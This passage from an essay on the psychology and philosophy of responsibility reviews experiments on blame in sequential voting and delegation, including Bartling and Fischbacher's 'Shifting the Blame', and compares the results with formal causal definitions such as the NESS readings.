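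But even when the team was already certain to lose, participants blamed the third athlete more for a low score than for a high one, though no score could have helped. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider whether the performance would have mattered if the teammates had done better. They add that an athlete who knows the team has lost may not try, so a low score is weaker evidence of poor ability. The reduced blame may therefore reflect a judgement about the athlete more than a judgement about causation.

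Acting last can also increase blame. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) recounts a 1990 experiment in which Jones and Cooper each toss a coin and win $1,000 apiece if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. Asked who would blame the other more, 92% of participants said Jones would blame Cooper. Under the but-for test, both tosses caused the mismatch equally. The psychologist Barbara Spellman's 1997 model measures how much each event changed the probability of the outcome, much as Vallentyne does. Jones's toss left the chance of winning at 50%, while Cooper's reduced it to zero.

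Spellman's model fails when a later act produces the outcome before an earlier one can. In a 2003 study, someone poisons a victim, but another attacker kills the victim before the poison does. Participants rated the final attack as the more important cause, although the poison had already made death almost certain. CNESS and Halpern's definition give the same result, because the poison had not finished taking effect.

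### Three open votes with money at stake

*Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) came closest to testing the open ballot. Its 144 participants formed groups of three voters and three receivers. The voters chose in turn, each seeing the earlier votes, whether all six people would get 5 points or the voters would get 9 each and the receivers 1 each. An option needed two votes to win. One receiver, picked at random, could then pay a point to deduct up to seven points from the voters. Every receiver stated in advance what they would deduct after each of the eight possible voting sequences.

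The table shows the average deductions when the unequal allocation won, along with the voters who count as causes or as responsible under each test. The strategy reading depends on the voters' plans, so the table assumes that each would have voted the same way whatever the others did.

| Votes in order | Points deducted from voters 1, 2 and 3 | Record reading | Conditional reading | Strategy reading | Power to prevent |
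|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50, 1.85, 0.86 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | nobody |
| unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86, 1.92, 0.26 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | nobody |
| unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68, 0.07, 2.39 | 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11, 1.83, 2.33 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

Only the strategy reading identifies exactly the voters who lost a substantial number of points. Under the same assumption, the but-for test gives the same results except after three unequal votes, when it identifies no cause. The receivers clearly did not accept the excuse that the unequal allocation would have won anyway, since the first two voters lost nearly as much after three unequal votes as after two.

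However, the strategy reading succeeds here only because it identifies everyone who voted for the unequal allocation. Receivers also punished such votes when the equal allocation won, so there was no bad outcome to cause. When only one voter chose the unequal allocation, that voter lost 1.33 points if they voted first, 1.43 if second and 0.92 if third.

Receivers deducted 0.86 points from a third voter who chose the unequal allocation after it had already won, and slightly more, 0.92 points, from one who chose it after it had already lost. If they had punished the late vote for contributing to the outcome, they should have deducted more when the unequal allocation won. They therefore appear to have punished what the vote revealed about the voter.

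Causation may still explain part of the rest. Bartling and colleagues call a voter pivotal if their vote completed the majority. This is the idea behind strict causation, and it differs from pivotality in the team experiments. Pivotal voters lost 2.12 points on average, while others who chose the unequal allocation when the result was still open lost 1.72. Completing the majority added about 0.4 points to the loss even after they controlled for the outcome, the vote and whether the vote could still affect the result. But when all three voters chose the unequal allocation, the difference between the first and second voters was not statistically significant.

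Some voters seem to have anticipated this. Of the 43 who always chose the unequal allocation when they had the deciding last vote, nine voted for the equal one as second voter after an unequal first vote. This left the decisive vote, and some of the punishment, to the last voter. Second voters who did this could expect 7.75 points, compared with 7.10 for those who completed the majority themselves.

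### Five voters, and a preselected option

*Blame and praise* (Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to five voters. When receivers could only punish, the voter who completed an unfair majority lost 1.52 points on average, compared with 1.18 for the first unfair voter and 0.99 for the second. Unfair votes cast after the majority was complete drew less punishment. When receivers could both punish and reward, completing the majority no longer made a significant difference.

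Each person's vote explained more of the punishment than any other factor. But the 30 receivers who could only punish fell into three groups. About 30% punished little or not at all. The largest group punished votes that could still affect the result, especially the one that completed the majority. The third group punished mainly according to whether a vote was unfair. The groups are too small to show how common each type is, but people evidently disagree about whether a late vote deserves as much blame as an earlier one.

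Kraus (2026) again used three voters in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, a study with 270 participants. One allocation was preselected as the default, and in half of the versions university entrance grades determined who became a voter. Receivers punished the first person to choose the unequal allocation most strongly, and completing the majority was no longer the main reason for punishment. Kraus does not consider this a failed replication in the narrow sense, because the procedure had changed.

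None of the formal tests gives special weight to the first unequal vote merely because it came first. The but-for test could give it more weight if later voters would have followed the first voter's example, as the fourth bystander would have followed the third. Kraus's result conflicts with that of Bhatia and colleagues, who found no extra punishment for the first unfair voter. Kraus's result is closer to that of *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* (Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, 2015), in which participants mainly punished the person who had the power to make the proposal and the largest share of the votes.

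### Handing the decision to someone else

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, let people hand over a decision directly, whereas a voter in an open ballot can pass on the decisive vote only indirectly. A "dictator" could choose between two ways of dividing points among four players, or delegate the choice to a second player. The equal division gave everyone 5 points. The unequal one gave the dictator and the second player 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. One of the receivers could then punish the dictator or the second player. The main version had 144 participants.

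If the second player chose the unfair allocation, receivers punished mainly that player and punished the dictator very little. Dictators delegated three times as often when receivers could punish as when they could not. The dictator could have guaranteed a fair result by choosing it directly, so both players are responsible under the but-for test, the power to prevent, and the conditional and strategy readings of NESS. The dictator avoids responsibility only under the record reading and strict causation, as Ida does when Jon watches her load the gun and then fires it.

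In another version, with 132 participants, dictators could delegate only to a die that gave the unfair allocation with probability 0.4. Dictators who used the die were blamed less than those who chose the unfair allocation themselves, but more than those who delegated to a person. Heitzig and Hiller's first measure, the increase in the guaranteed probability of a bad outcome, predicts this order. A dictator scores 1 for choosing the unfair allocation, 0.4 for using the die and 0 for delegating to a person, who could still choose fairly.

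Bartling and Fischbacher propose a related measure that divides responsibility in proportion to how much each action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. It predicted punishment in their experiment better than standard models of fairness and reciprocity. In the experiment with five voters, however, it explained less of the punishment than each person's vote did.

In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let the second player choose only between two unfair allocations after the dictator delegated. Receivers still punished the dictator less than one who chose unfairly without delegating, and they punished the second player more. The second player's choice came too late to prevent the unfairness, so only the record reading makes it a cause. The same feature of that reading makes a journalist's obituary a cause of the death it reports. When the second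 player only started a random draw between the two allocations, receivers did not punish that player more.

### From people's judgements to a definition

Heitzig and Hiller do not intend their definitions to describe how people judge responsibility, so these results cannot refute the definitions. A definition may be useful because it corrects people's judgements. If a company's managers can avoid blame for an unpopular decision by having a powerless subordinate announce it, whoever designs the liability rules has a reason not to assign blame as the receivers did.

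The experiments matter when someone defends or rejects a definition by appealing to common opinion. One objection to the record reading is that most people would blame Ida for openly loading the gun that Jon fires. Anyone who objects this way must explain why receivers hardly punished dictators who openly handed the decision to someone else. One possible explanation is that a dictator who delegates may hope for a fair choice, and most of the second players did choose fairly. Ida has no such excuse if she knew what Jon wanted the gun for. But this explanation depends on what the players expected or intended, which none of the three readings includes.

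Punishment is also an imperfect measure of perceived causation, as the deductions for harmless votes show. Ratings have a similar problem, because participants may take "responsible" to mean that someone caused the result, performed badly or deserves criticism. To isolate causation, an experiment would have to vary a player's causal role while keeping the player's choice, knowledge and apparent motives the same.

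The voting experiment by Bartling and colleagues could be adapted to test whether blame for an early vote depends on how later voters would have responded to a different one. Each voter chose in advance what to do at every decision point, so the experimenters knew the full plans on which the but-for test and the strategy reading depend. The receivers saw only the votes. If they also saw the plans, their deductions after three unequal votes could be compared across two cases. In the first, the second voter would have copied an equal vote, which would have changed the outcome. In the second, both later voters would have chosen the unequal allocation regardless. The deductions would show whether people blame the first voter more in the first case.
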